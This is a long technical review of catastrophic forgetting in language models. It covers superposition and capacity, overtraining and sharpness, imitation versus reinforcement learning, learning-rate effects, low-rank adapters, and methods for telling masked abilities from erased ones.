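If every direction has length 1, a later layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of its direction, wᵢ, with the activity:

reading of i = strength of i + sum over other active features j of (strength of j) × (wᵢ · wⱼ)

The dot product wᵢ · wⱼ is the interference between the two features. It is 0 if their directions are at right angles and 1 if they are the same.

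The dot product of two random directions in m dimensions is typically about 1/√m in size, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. It can be positive or negative, so the interference from several features partly cancels. If k other features are active at strength 1, the total noise is typically √(k/m). For 50 other features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.11, compared with a signal of 1.

The number of stored features does not appear in this formula, because an inactive feature adds no noise. The number still matters indirectly, because each inactive feature is another place where noise can be mistaken for a signal. Suppose the next layer treats any reading above 0.5 as a signal. With 50 features active, noise would cause about 0.03 false alarms on average among 10,000 stored features, and about 3 among a million. With 500 active, the noise would rise to 0.35 and cause hundreds of false alarms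 among only 10,000 stored features. A new ability therefore interferes little with old ones if its features are rarely active at the same time as theirs. This might be true of features for Spanish words when the network is processing English text.

Training can also find better arrangements than random ones. Shi and colleagues describe three features in two dimensions, pointing 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the readings for the other two are negative, and a unit that turns negative values into zero removes the error. But if all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the activity is the same as if none were active. The survey adds that computing new features from old ones can take more width than storing them, so the number of features a layer can store may overstate the number of abilities a network can have.

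Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are poor evidence that a network is short of room, although superposition was first proposed to explain them. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. Such neurons can also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues describe simple networks that had enough dimensions for every feature, but in which several features still settled on the same neuron because of the random starting weights.

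A network can also run short of neurons while it has enough weights. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained a network with eight hidden neurons to detect whether all four inputs in any of eight groups were on. It was right 78.7% of the time. They then divided the same number of non-zero weights among 16 neurons and continued training. Accuracy reached 99.4% when they kept the weights for each group together, and 88.7% when they divided them at random. The number of non-zero weights hadn't changed, so the gain came from the groups sharing neurons less.

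### A small model filled with English

The clearest case of a language model running out of room is a 6-million-weight model from Marek and colleagues. Once it had trained on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per weight, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

The researchers also varied how long they pretrained this model and, separately, compared models of different sizes that had reached the same loss before fine-tuning. They then trained each model towards a fixed target loss on Spanish while penalising changes to its earlier predictions. Every model reached the target under a weak penalty but forgot a great deal. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but the smallest models and those pretrained longest then failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. The size comparison does not test the effect of room alone, because larger models usually need fewer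 tokens to reach the same loss.

When a network had room for new abilities, replay prevented nearly all the forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it mathematics but made it worse at general text. It forgot least when the researchers penalised changes to its predictions on general text, and for this penalty, text the model had generated worked as well as the original training data. With LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning. Across models of many sizes, adding the penalty reduced forgetting far more than making the model larger did.

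Forgetting also depended on the learning rate. The researchers pretrained small models to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish, using different learning rates. The models forgot least after a high rate in pretraining and a low one in fine-tuning. All the models were the same size and reached the same losses, so the extra forgetting at other rates was avoidable. However, halving the fine-tuning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed, and below a certain point it brings no further benefit. With replay, the models could train at a high rate and still forget little.

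Finally, Marek and colleagues tested replay on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released chatbot model with about a billion weights. They taught it Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, from about 200,000 examples. The model's original training data is not public, so to get a substitute they gave the model only the marker that begins a text and let it write. It produced passages resembling ordinary training data, such as the title of a medical trial and the opening of an essay on Cinderella. Penalising changes to its predictions on such passages during the Verilog training almost eliminated the drop in its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Passages from the training data of another model, OLMo 3, worked equally well.

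But when the researchers used the OLMo 3 passages as ordinary training examples, the model forgot more than with no replay. They suggest it was learning a second new body of text in addition to Verilog. The penalty avoids this because it only discourages changes to the model's earlier predictions.

### Full or fragile?

Longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was more than 2% worse on several standard tests. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a model with 7 billion weights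 trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, as one would expect if the smaller model was running out of room.

Springer and colleagues instead concluded that long pretraining makes a model fragile. They pretrained small models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. Noise contains nothing to learn, so the damage can't have come from new knowledge taking room from old knowledge. This doesn't rule out a role for capacity, because a fuller network may have fewer spare weights to absorb the noise.

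Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) considered the capacity explanation in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. If a model had to give up a fixed amount of old knowledge to fit the new data, the learning rate used in fine-tuning should not affect how much it forgets. They fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each at different learning rates and compared the results at the same training loss. Models trained at lower rates had forgotten less, so some of the forgetting at higher rates was avoidable.

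They trace the fragility to the common practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. If the loss has curvature c in some direction, each step of ordinary gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate. When c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training cannot settle there. Lowering η lets the weights settle in a sharper minimum, where a given change in weights does more damage.

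In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and then fell. Estimated sharpness was flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply, and forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the model had been gradually filling up, forgetting should have risen throughout pretraining. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The falling learning rate is also unlikely to be the only cause, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their controlled runs, yet the models pretrained for longer were more fragile.

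Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the sharpness deliberately in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. At each step, their method moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the slope there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours flat minima. They trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 tokens per weight, and then fine-tuned them on computer code. When compared at the same loss on code, the models' loss on the original text had risen by 0.1 with this method and by 0.5 with standard training.

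The two kinds of model had the same number of weights and had trained on the same number of tokens, so most of the damage after standard training was overwriting. The advantage remained when the researchers compared models that had been equally good before fine-tuning. They also took an existing model with a billion weights, which had trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it with the method for another 50 billion. This reduced forgetting by 31% after the model was then trained on mathematics. The remaining loss could be crowding out, or overwriting that a better method would prevent.

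These results are compatible with the saturated model of Marek and colleagues, which was a tenth the size of the 60-million-weight models and trained on about five times as many tokens per weight. But they mean that overtraining is a poor sign that a model is full.

Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things, whether or not it forgets old ones. This is called loss of plasticity. According to Springer and colleagues, most studies of it have used small networks or reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Suggested causes include larger weights, units that have stopped responding, and a loss that has become more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Resetting some of the weights can help without adding capacity, so a network can lose plasticity while it still has spare capacity.

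Language models may have a related problem. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports that the longer a model is pretrained, the less it gains from a second stage of pretraining. Marek and colleagues added only one new task in most of their experiments, but they warn, citing *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare and colleagues, 2024), that a long series of tasks could cause problems of this kind.

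### Forgetting one feature at a time

Researchers have recently begun to look for crowding inside networks. One measure is the share of a layer's capacity that each feature has:

capacity of i = (vᵢ · vᵢ)² / sum over all features j, including i, of (vᵢ · vⱼ)²

Here vᵢ is the feature's direction multiplied by how strongly the layer represents it. A feature that overlaps with no others has a capacity of 1. The three features at 120 degrees each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, for a total of 2, the number of dimensions. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so once a layer reaches that limit, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it. A feature can lose capacity without the network losing an ability, because overlapping features interfere only when they are active together.

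Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguish three kinds of damage to a feature. The feature may overlap more with others, become weaker, or change so that later layers no longer use it correctly. The last kind resembles masking, since the layer still represents the feature.

The researchers trained an image network on ten kinds of picture, two at a time, and tracked the five most important features for each pair. Accuracy on earlier pairs fell, but the overlap between features stayed largely stable. To test whether the output layer was misreading the features, they built new output weights that matched the features' current directions. This restored accuracy on the first pair but made little difference for the others, so the main cause was probably that features had faded, which happened without them crowding closer together. Overlap was higher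 in another version of the experiment. The study was small, and its method for finding features is approximate.

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, used artificial data so that they knew what the features were. They gave the network fewer dimensions than each task had features, and used replay throughout. Overlap tended to grow as the network learned more tasks. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapping were most at risk of fading, while strong features often survived despite the overlap. This fits the prediction from the reading studies that weak skills should suffer most, although the researchers measured how strongly the network represented each feature, not how accurately it performed a skill.

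### How full are deployed models?

The number of training tokens per weight gives a rough idea of how likely a model is to run out of room. Marek and colleagues note that pretraining uses computing power most efficiently at about 7 to 20 tokens per weight, but that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 to make them good as well as cheap to run. These small models are well past the point at which the 6-million-weight model was full. A trillion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Llama 3 8B, would get only 15 per weight. To reach 17,000 per weight, it would need 17,000 trillion tokens. Small models are therefore much more likely than the largest ones to have a general shortage of room.

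This comparison assumes that models of all sizes fill up at about the same ratio, which nobody has shown. The ratio also ignores what the text contains, even though a million copies of one page would take up little room. Marek and colleagues did not measure stored information directly, and most of their models had no more than 46 million weights.

The Verilog experiment is more direct evidence, because it used a released model. It suggests that even a model with a billion weights can have room for a new programming language. Still, 200,000 examples are few compared with the amount of data used in pretraining, and three tests could easily miss the loss of rarely used knowledge.

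The effects of compression suggest that common skills don't fill all of a model's capacity, since compression should do more harm if they did. When Allen-Zhu and Li stored each weight of their trained models in 8 bits, the models kept all their knowledge, but at 4 bits their capacity fell from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. Morris and colleagues note that language models can keep much of their usefulness when developers compress them to fewer than 2 bits per weight. But a compressed model may lose many rare facts without doing much worse on standard tests. Sharpness also matters, since Watts and colleagues reduced the damage from 4-bit compression by 40% with a training method that finds flatter solutions.

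The largest models are most likely to run short of room for rare facts, and perhaps for the vocabulary and facts of many languages at once. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. A model too small to hold all of Wikidata could therefore still have plenty of room for a new skill. No one knows how much of a large deployed model's capacity is already in use.

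## How much do language models lose when they are trained further?

Developers rarely know how full a model is, but they can measure what it loses when they train it further. They usually compare its average test score before and after, but gains on some questions can hide losses on others. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on 256 medical exam questions and then tested it on four other tasks. Its average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points, but 3.56% of its answers had gone from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right.

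### Right to wrong, wrong to right

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the answers that switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right for about 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public tests. They counted answers one by one because facts are not interchangeable. If a model forgets one American president and learns another, its score stays the same, but it now gives wrong answers about the first president.

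Some switches are only luck. On a question with four options, a model that doesn't know the answer guesses right a quarter of the time, and the next time it may guess wrong. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many losses luck would produce and subtract them:

share guessed right before = share wrong before / (number of options − 1)

losses from luck = share guessed right before × share wrong after

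A model that scores 80% on four-option questions both before and after training would, by this estimate, have guessed right on about 6.7% of them. The correction is 6.7% × 20%, or 1.3 points, which is probably too small. The model didn't know the answers to the questions it guessed right, so if it made new guesses it would miss three quarters of them, or 5% of the test. Even after the correction, a model that had forgotten nothing could appear to have lost nearly 4% of its answers. The error may be smaller in practice, because models can repeat their guesses. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed one model, INTELLECT-2, which lost only 1.3% and gained 1.4%.

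For most of the models, between 3% and 13% of all questions went from right to wrong. The table gives some of the results, corrected for luck. Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model to answer requests, and reasoning training teaches it to work through a problem step by step before answering.

| Further training | Model | Weights | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 7.6% | 6.2% |
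| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 billion | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 7 billion | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Reasoning, from a pretrained model | QwQ | 32 billion | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 | 7 billion | 7.7% | 9.1% |
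| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 | 32 billion | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker2 | 32 billion | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Reasoning about code, large dataset | Nemotron | 14 billion | 14.9% | 5.8% |
| Mathematics, large dataset | OpenMath2 | 8 billion | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Larger models mostly lost less, although the difference was small for pretraining on code. The subject of the questions mattered more than model size. QwQ lost 1.5% of its answers in mathematics and gained 22.5%, but on questions about sports and films it lost 15.7% and gained 2.9%. An average over all subjects would show an improvement even though the model got worse on sports and films.

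A model can be marked wrong on a test without having lost the knowledge being tested. When Harmon and colleagues read the answers, they found that models trained on code sometimes put the right answer inside a program, or replied with a number when the test asked for a letter. The code-pretrained models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when the prompt was only a question, but much less when it included a few worked examples. Some of the losses in the table are therefore masking, and the largest losses are the least reliable evidence of forgetting. The 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost 21.4%, mainly because it stopped following the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

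### Changes in behaviour

Thede and colleagues' CapTrack tests measure both a model's knowledge and how it answers. They used two methods to train seven chat models, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical material. One method trained the models to imitate 60,000 example answers. The other, direct preference optimisation, trained them to favour the better answer in each pair. Under matched training conditions, imitation lowered the models' scores by an average of 12.7% of their starting values, and preference training lowered them by 2.7%.

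After training to imitate legal answers, the Llama models lost 4.3% of their score for knowledge and skills but up to 29.4% of their score across languages. The Gemma models' answers became 39.3% less wordy, and their tendency to attempt incomplete requests fell by 54.9%. The Qwen models changed much less on most measures. Thede and colleagues note that not every change is harmful, and a lawyer may prefer shorter answers. The percentages are relative to starting values, so they exaggerate losses in skills that were weak to begin with.

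Model size made no consistent difference in these tests. This result may differ from that of Harmon and colleagues because they compared sizes within one model family on multiple-choice questions, while Thede and colleagues tested many kinds of behaviour. Thede and colleagues also used one training configuration for every model, and settings that suit a small model may be too harsh for a large one.

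### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a fixed set of answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a language model with 3 billion weights, which learned mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the model was learning mathematics.

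*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap. In the main comparison, the imitated answers came from a model with 70 billion weights. The arithmetic task was to combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Imitation: new task | Imitation: old tasks | Reinforcement: new task | Reinforcement: old tasks |
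|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

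Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in several ways, and both teams tried to find which one reduces forgetting. One difference is that reinforcement learning can push the model away from bad answers as well as towards good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues removed that feature, and the model still forgot little. When they added bad answers to training on fixed examples, the model forgot roughly as much as with plain imitation. Chen and colleagues removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which made little difference in most cases. Both teams concluded that training on answers the model has just written itself, which researchers call on-policy data, is what reduces forgetting.

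The answers can be slightly out of date without causing much forgetting. Chen and colleagues had a model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained it to imitate the correct ones, and it forgot little or nothing. It forgot a great deal when it wrote all its answers once, before training began.

Yet among the released models that Harmon and colleagues examined, reinforcement learning and imitation led to similar losses of old abilities. This comparison is weaker evidence about the methods because the models also differed in their starting points and in the amount and kind of training data.

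### Does KL divergence predict the loss?

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from those of the starting model, as measured by the KL divergence. A new task often has many correct solutions, some closer to the starting model than others. Suppose a network is trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counts as a correct answer. For one image of an even digit, the network initially gives a probability of 40% to "4", 20% to "8" and 40% to odd digits in total. If training removes the wrong answers and scales up the right ones in proportion, the network ends with 67% on "4" and 33% on "8". If it is trained on examples where the answer is always "8", it ends with 100% on "8". Both solutions are correct, but the divergence from the starting probabilities is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51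 for the first and ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 for the second.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the correct solution closest to the original model. They then trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, trained it further only on labeling digits as even or odd, and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in activity explained 52% to 55%.

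The researchers also tested whether staying close to the starting network reduces forgetting. They trained the network to imitate the correct labels closest to what it would already have produced, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So imitation does not have to cause more forgetting if the examples are close to what the model would have said. In the language models, KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs had shifted from the original's, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

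Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. Part of the difference may come from their pooling of different tasks, because the divergence varied enormously between tasks. A Qwen model trained to imitate answers to general-knowledge questions had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on its old tasks, while a Llama model that learned arithmetic by reinforcement had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing. Raw divergences from different tasks are evidently not comparable. Even within a single task, a larger divergence did not always mean a larger loss. On general knowledge, a small Llama model lost 34.6 points at a divergence of 39.3, but only 28.9 points at 48.4.

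Chen and colleagues' model forgot heavily even though it imitated its own earlier correct answers. This seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' proof that keeping only the correct answers a model already gives leads to the solution closest to the original model. A likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues' model overshot, because it trained repeatedly on a few fixed answers to each question and moved well past the distribution they came from. If so, such examples move a model toward the closest solution, but whether it stops there depends on the training settings.

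In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied a 3-billion-weight Qwen model that had learned to answer science questions. They looked for the attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, that it relied on. Of the 297 heads that mattered in the starting model, about 68% still mattered after reinforcement learning and 52% after imitation. The reinforcement-trained model also kept more of its old skills, even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger.

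This is weaker evidence against KL divergence than it seems. Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe measuring the divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues' claim is about divergence on the new task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also identified the heads using chemistry questions, so the surviving heads may not be the ones that support the old skills. And they started reinforcement learning from the model that had already learned by imitation, so they measured the effect of adding reinforcement learning to imitation.

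### Smaller steps

The learning rate may explain much of the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated several of the earlier experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches. In one, a 7-billion-weight model learned to use software tools by imitation. With gentler settings, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task and 9.27 points higher on the old ones than it did with the settings that gave the best new-task score. The tool test has only 97 questions, so the 1.03-point drop amounted to about one question.

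They also returned to the worst case in the table above, the Llama model that lost 38.5 points while learning general knowledge. With other training settings, imitation matched the gain from reinforcement learning and caused essentially no forgetting. This is strong evidence that most of the original loss was overwriting, since a model of the same size could hold both the old skills and the new one. It also shows that a model can keep its old skills without training on its own answers.

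On-policy training may still be less sensitive to the choice of settings. Joshi and colleagues mainly compared imitation with self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and then learns from a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. Self-distillation worked well over a wider range of settings, but it too could cause heavy forgetting when the researchers chose settings only for performance on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried many settings and still found that imitation caused more forgetting, so it is unclear whether careful tuning always removes the difference.

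A high learning rate may not even help with the new task. Cho and colleagues taught a model with 1.7 billion weights to judge what position a text takes on a topic. At the lowest rate they tried, the model gained 12.0 points on the new task and kept 97.0% of its right answers on four other tasks. At 30 times that rate, it gained 9.7 points and kept 82.2%. At 100 times, it got 2.1 points worse at the new task and kept only 32.9%. They ran each setting only twice, and one intermediate rate gave very uneven gains.

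In other cases a low rate prevents learning. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught two models facts about 200 fictitious authors, and a small learning rate left them far behind. Their solution was to change the rate during training:

learning rate = base rate / √(recent average loss)

The researchers proved that the possible forgetting in one small step grows roughly with the learning rate times the square root of the loss. Their schedule keeps that product about constant, so a loss of 4 gives half the learning rate of a loss of 1. The loss is usually highest at the start, when the examples are least familiar and their gradients tend to be large. The proof covers only plain gradient descent and gives an upper limit, so it doesn't predict how much a model will actually forget.

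The next table shows accuracy on the new facts, followed by the average change in points on four older tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: old tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Ordinary imitation | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
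| Low-rank adapter | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Rate adjusted to the loss | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Across all of Prashant and colleagues' tasks, the adjusted rate reduced forgetting by 93% on average. The comparison with rival methods may overstate its advantage somewhat, because they selected the versions of those methods by accuracy on the new task alone, a practice Joshi and colleagues warn against. Still, the same weights clearly held both the new facts and the old skills.

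### What low-rank adapters protect

Low-rank adapters are the small sets of weights that LoRA adds to a frozen model. If W is a table of the original weights, the model computes with

W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and an adapter of rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

Freezing W lets the developer restore the old model exactly by removing the adapter, but this also removes the new skill. Freezing doesn't protect the old skills while the adapter is in use, because every answer then depends on the sum of W and the adapter. Even a small addition to W can do a lot of damage if it is in a direction that the old skills depend on.

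Adapters also protect old abilities unevenly. In Prashant and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model with an adapter lost less than one point on each of two common-sense tests but 15.7 points on following instructions. The Qwen model lost 6.9 points on one of those common-sense tests with an adapter, compared with 2.0 after ordinary training. When Thede and colleagues varied the rank, higher ranks brought both more legal skill and more forgetting. Averaging the weights of the old and new models produced the same trade-off. Lowering an adapter's rank therefore works much like a general limit on learning, which restricts useful changes along with harmful ones.

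### Three predictions from reading

Studies of readers and image networks did not settle whether old skills survive because they are strong or because they stay in use. In language models, strength is clearly not enough. Before training, judges preferred the answers of Chen and colleagues' Llama model to GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons. That figure fell to 0.0% after the model learned arithmetic by imitation, but was 42.0% when it learned by reinforcement learning instead. Gentle imitation also preserved old skills that the new examples did not deliberately rehearse, so practice is not essential. Children learn to read slowly, so their face recognition could have survived for the same reason.

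The second prediction was that losses would fall mostly on related skills that are weak or still growing. The results of Harmon and colleagues mostly suggest the opposite. Dividing each loss by the share of questions the model truly knew beforehand allows a fairer comparison between strong and weak skills. By this measure, QwQ lost about 20% of what it knew about sports and films, one of its strongest subjects, and about 2% of its mathematics, one of its weaker ones. Mathematics was close to the new training and improved overall, while sports and films were far from it. Smaller models did lose a larger share of what they knew, which fits the prediction, but they differ from large models in more than the strength of their skills. The sports and film results also come from only two tests, so a change in answer format could affect them substantially.

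The evidence better supports the third prediction, that skills in the training mix survive. Cho and colleagues taught a 4-billion-weight model the text-position task and tested it on four old tasks that were never in the mix. Ordinary training lowered its accuracy on those tasks by 4.3 points. Adding practice on one other old task only reduced the loss to 4.0 points, but with practice on four other old tasks, accuracy rose by 0.9 points and the model learned the new task almost as well. Sufficiently varied practice can therefore also protect skills that the model doesn't rehearse.

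Practice does not always prevent forgetting. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal examples with general ones, the models did not forget consistently less. General examples also teach a model new ways of answering, so they are not purely practice of what it already does. Even practice in the right subject can fail. More pretraining on mathematics changed Qwen2.5-Math's answers from right to wrong on 7.5% of Harmon and colleagues' mathematics questions, and from wrong to right on only 4.3%. The tests were multiple-choice and included logic puzzles, so the model may have practised a different kind of mathematics from the kind they measured.

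Practice on old tasks also reduces new learning when training time is limited. Cho and colleagues used 59 of 256 training examples for old tasks, with answers that the model had written before training. The worst loss on an old task shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68, but the gain in medical knowledge fell from 1.17 to 0.49.

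## Is a lost ability erased or only harder to reach?

When a fine-tuned model starts getting a question wrong, its score doesn't show whether the answer is gone or only masked, meaning the model still stores it but no longer gives it when asked. Researchers look for surviving abilities by retraining the model briefly, reading its internal activity, changing the prompt or partly reversing the weight changes from fine-tuning. Any of these methods can also recreate an ability that was lost, so a recovery proves little without the right control.

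### Faster relearning

Savings, the measure that Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed from Ebbinghaus, compares relearning with first learning. The choice of comparison matters because a speech model that relearns its first language faster than it first learned it may be benefiting from what a second language taught it about speech. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) lists several comparisons that researchers have used, including the learner's own earlier progress and a model never trained on the material.

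*Lost but not erased* (2026) used the stricter comparison for speech models that had switched from one language to another. The researchers retrained these models on the first language, alongside models that had learned only the second, and counted the steps each needed to reach a set accuracy. The models with early exposure to the first language needed fewer steps, so they had retained some trace of it.

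Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that such traces can fade, so that an ability that is at first only masked is later lost. They trained a small language model on passages in English or French, then on English alone. The model stopped producing French long before step 100 of the English-only training. If French text was added back at that stage, the model recovered the language immediately. If it was added back after about step 100, the model relearned French much less well. At around the same point, the model's internal activity began to differ less between real French sentences and the same words in random order.

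The researchers explain the delay with an experiment on an artificial grammar. Pretraining used six ways of writing each symbol, and fine-tuning used only three of them. The model soon stopped producing the other three but could still interpret them for far longer. Luo and colleagues argue that the new data pushes the weights steadily in one direction at first, which changes what the model produces. Random differences between batches also move the weights, and this slowly damages what the model can interpret. With learning rate η, after t steps:

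distance from a steady push ≈ η × t

distance from random noise ≈ η × √t

At a tenth of the learning rate, masking should therefore take ten times as many steps and lasting loss a hundred times as many. Results at three learning rates fitted this pattern. This may be one reason fine-tuning at a low learning rate preserves old skills, since the model can learn the new task before much damage builds up. But in larger models trained to write code, Luo and colleagues found the two stages only in some cases.

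### Reading internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. If the probe can predict the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, that activity still contains the information.

*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) describes such a test on a Llama model of about a billion weights that learned to label relations between names in a text, a few labels at a time. When the researchers disabled parts of a system that protects old tasks, the model's accuracy on earlier labels fell by 80 to 82 points. A new probe still separated those labels nearly as well as before, but a probe from the undamaged model failed, so the activity had changed form while keeping the differences between labels. In a related run, a correction along a single direction closed 95% of the gap between the model's output layer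 and a new probe.

But a probe may pick up information that the model already had before it trained on the tasks. Over the full series of tasks, probes scored 77.2 on the trained model and 75.4 on a copy frozen after the first task. The frozen copy had not trained on the later tasks, so most of the information about them probably came from pretraining. The probe results show that the model could still tell the labels apart, but not that it kept the skill it had learned.

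Some probe tests find lasting loss. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports that a linear correction in image networks restored most of the accuracy on an old task, but some of the loss remained for nearly every training method. The remaining loss doesn't prove erasure, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form.

### Changing the prompt

In 2023 Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to treat a prompt as an example of the new task, while its old abilities remain. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, report an example that fits this idea. A model asked to judge whether one sentence follows from another replied "Health and Wellness", a label from a different task in its training.

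For each task, Sun and colleagues took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before later training but got wrong afterward. For each question, they searched by computer for a meaningless string of text that would make the model answer correctly when added to the instruction. The strings recovered more than 90% of the correct answers, and all of them for Mistral-7B on one task.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the search was given a target to steer the model toward. In one version the target was the correct answer, and the search might have steered the model to a wrong answer just as easily. In other versions the target was the first fifth of a correct explanation, which the researchers had found revealed little about the answer. Those versions are more convincing, but the best test would be whether a single string also worked on questions the search had not used.

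The researchers also gave models the beginning of a correct explanation. A model with 13 billion weights needed the first 40% of the explanation to return reliably to its old accuracy on two tasks, and one with half a billion needed 80%. With that much help, a model may be copying the reasoning rather than recalling how to do it.

### Undoing part of the weight change

Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights shows exactly how training changed them. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, then splits the change in each table of weights into simple patterns, each with its own strength.

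Palit and colleagues used this on OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. They taught it facts about invented people and, in a separate run, the manufacturers of real products. In both runs, the model's recall of facts it already knew collapsed. Recall recovered in the first run as training continued on the new facts alone, then slowly declined, but it never recovered in the product run. When they removed the strongest pattern from the change training had made to each table of weights, most of the old facts returned in both runs. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

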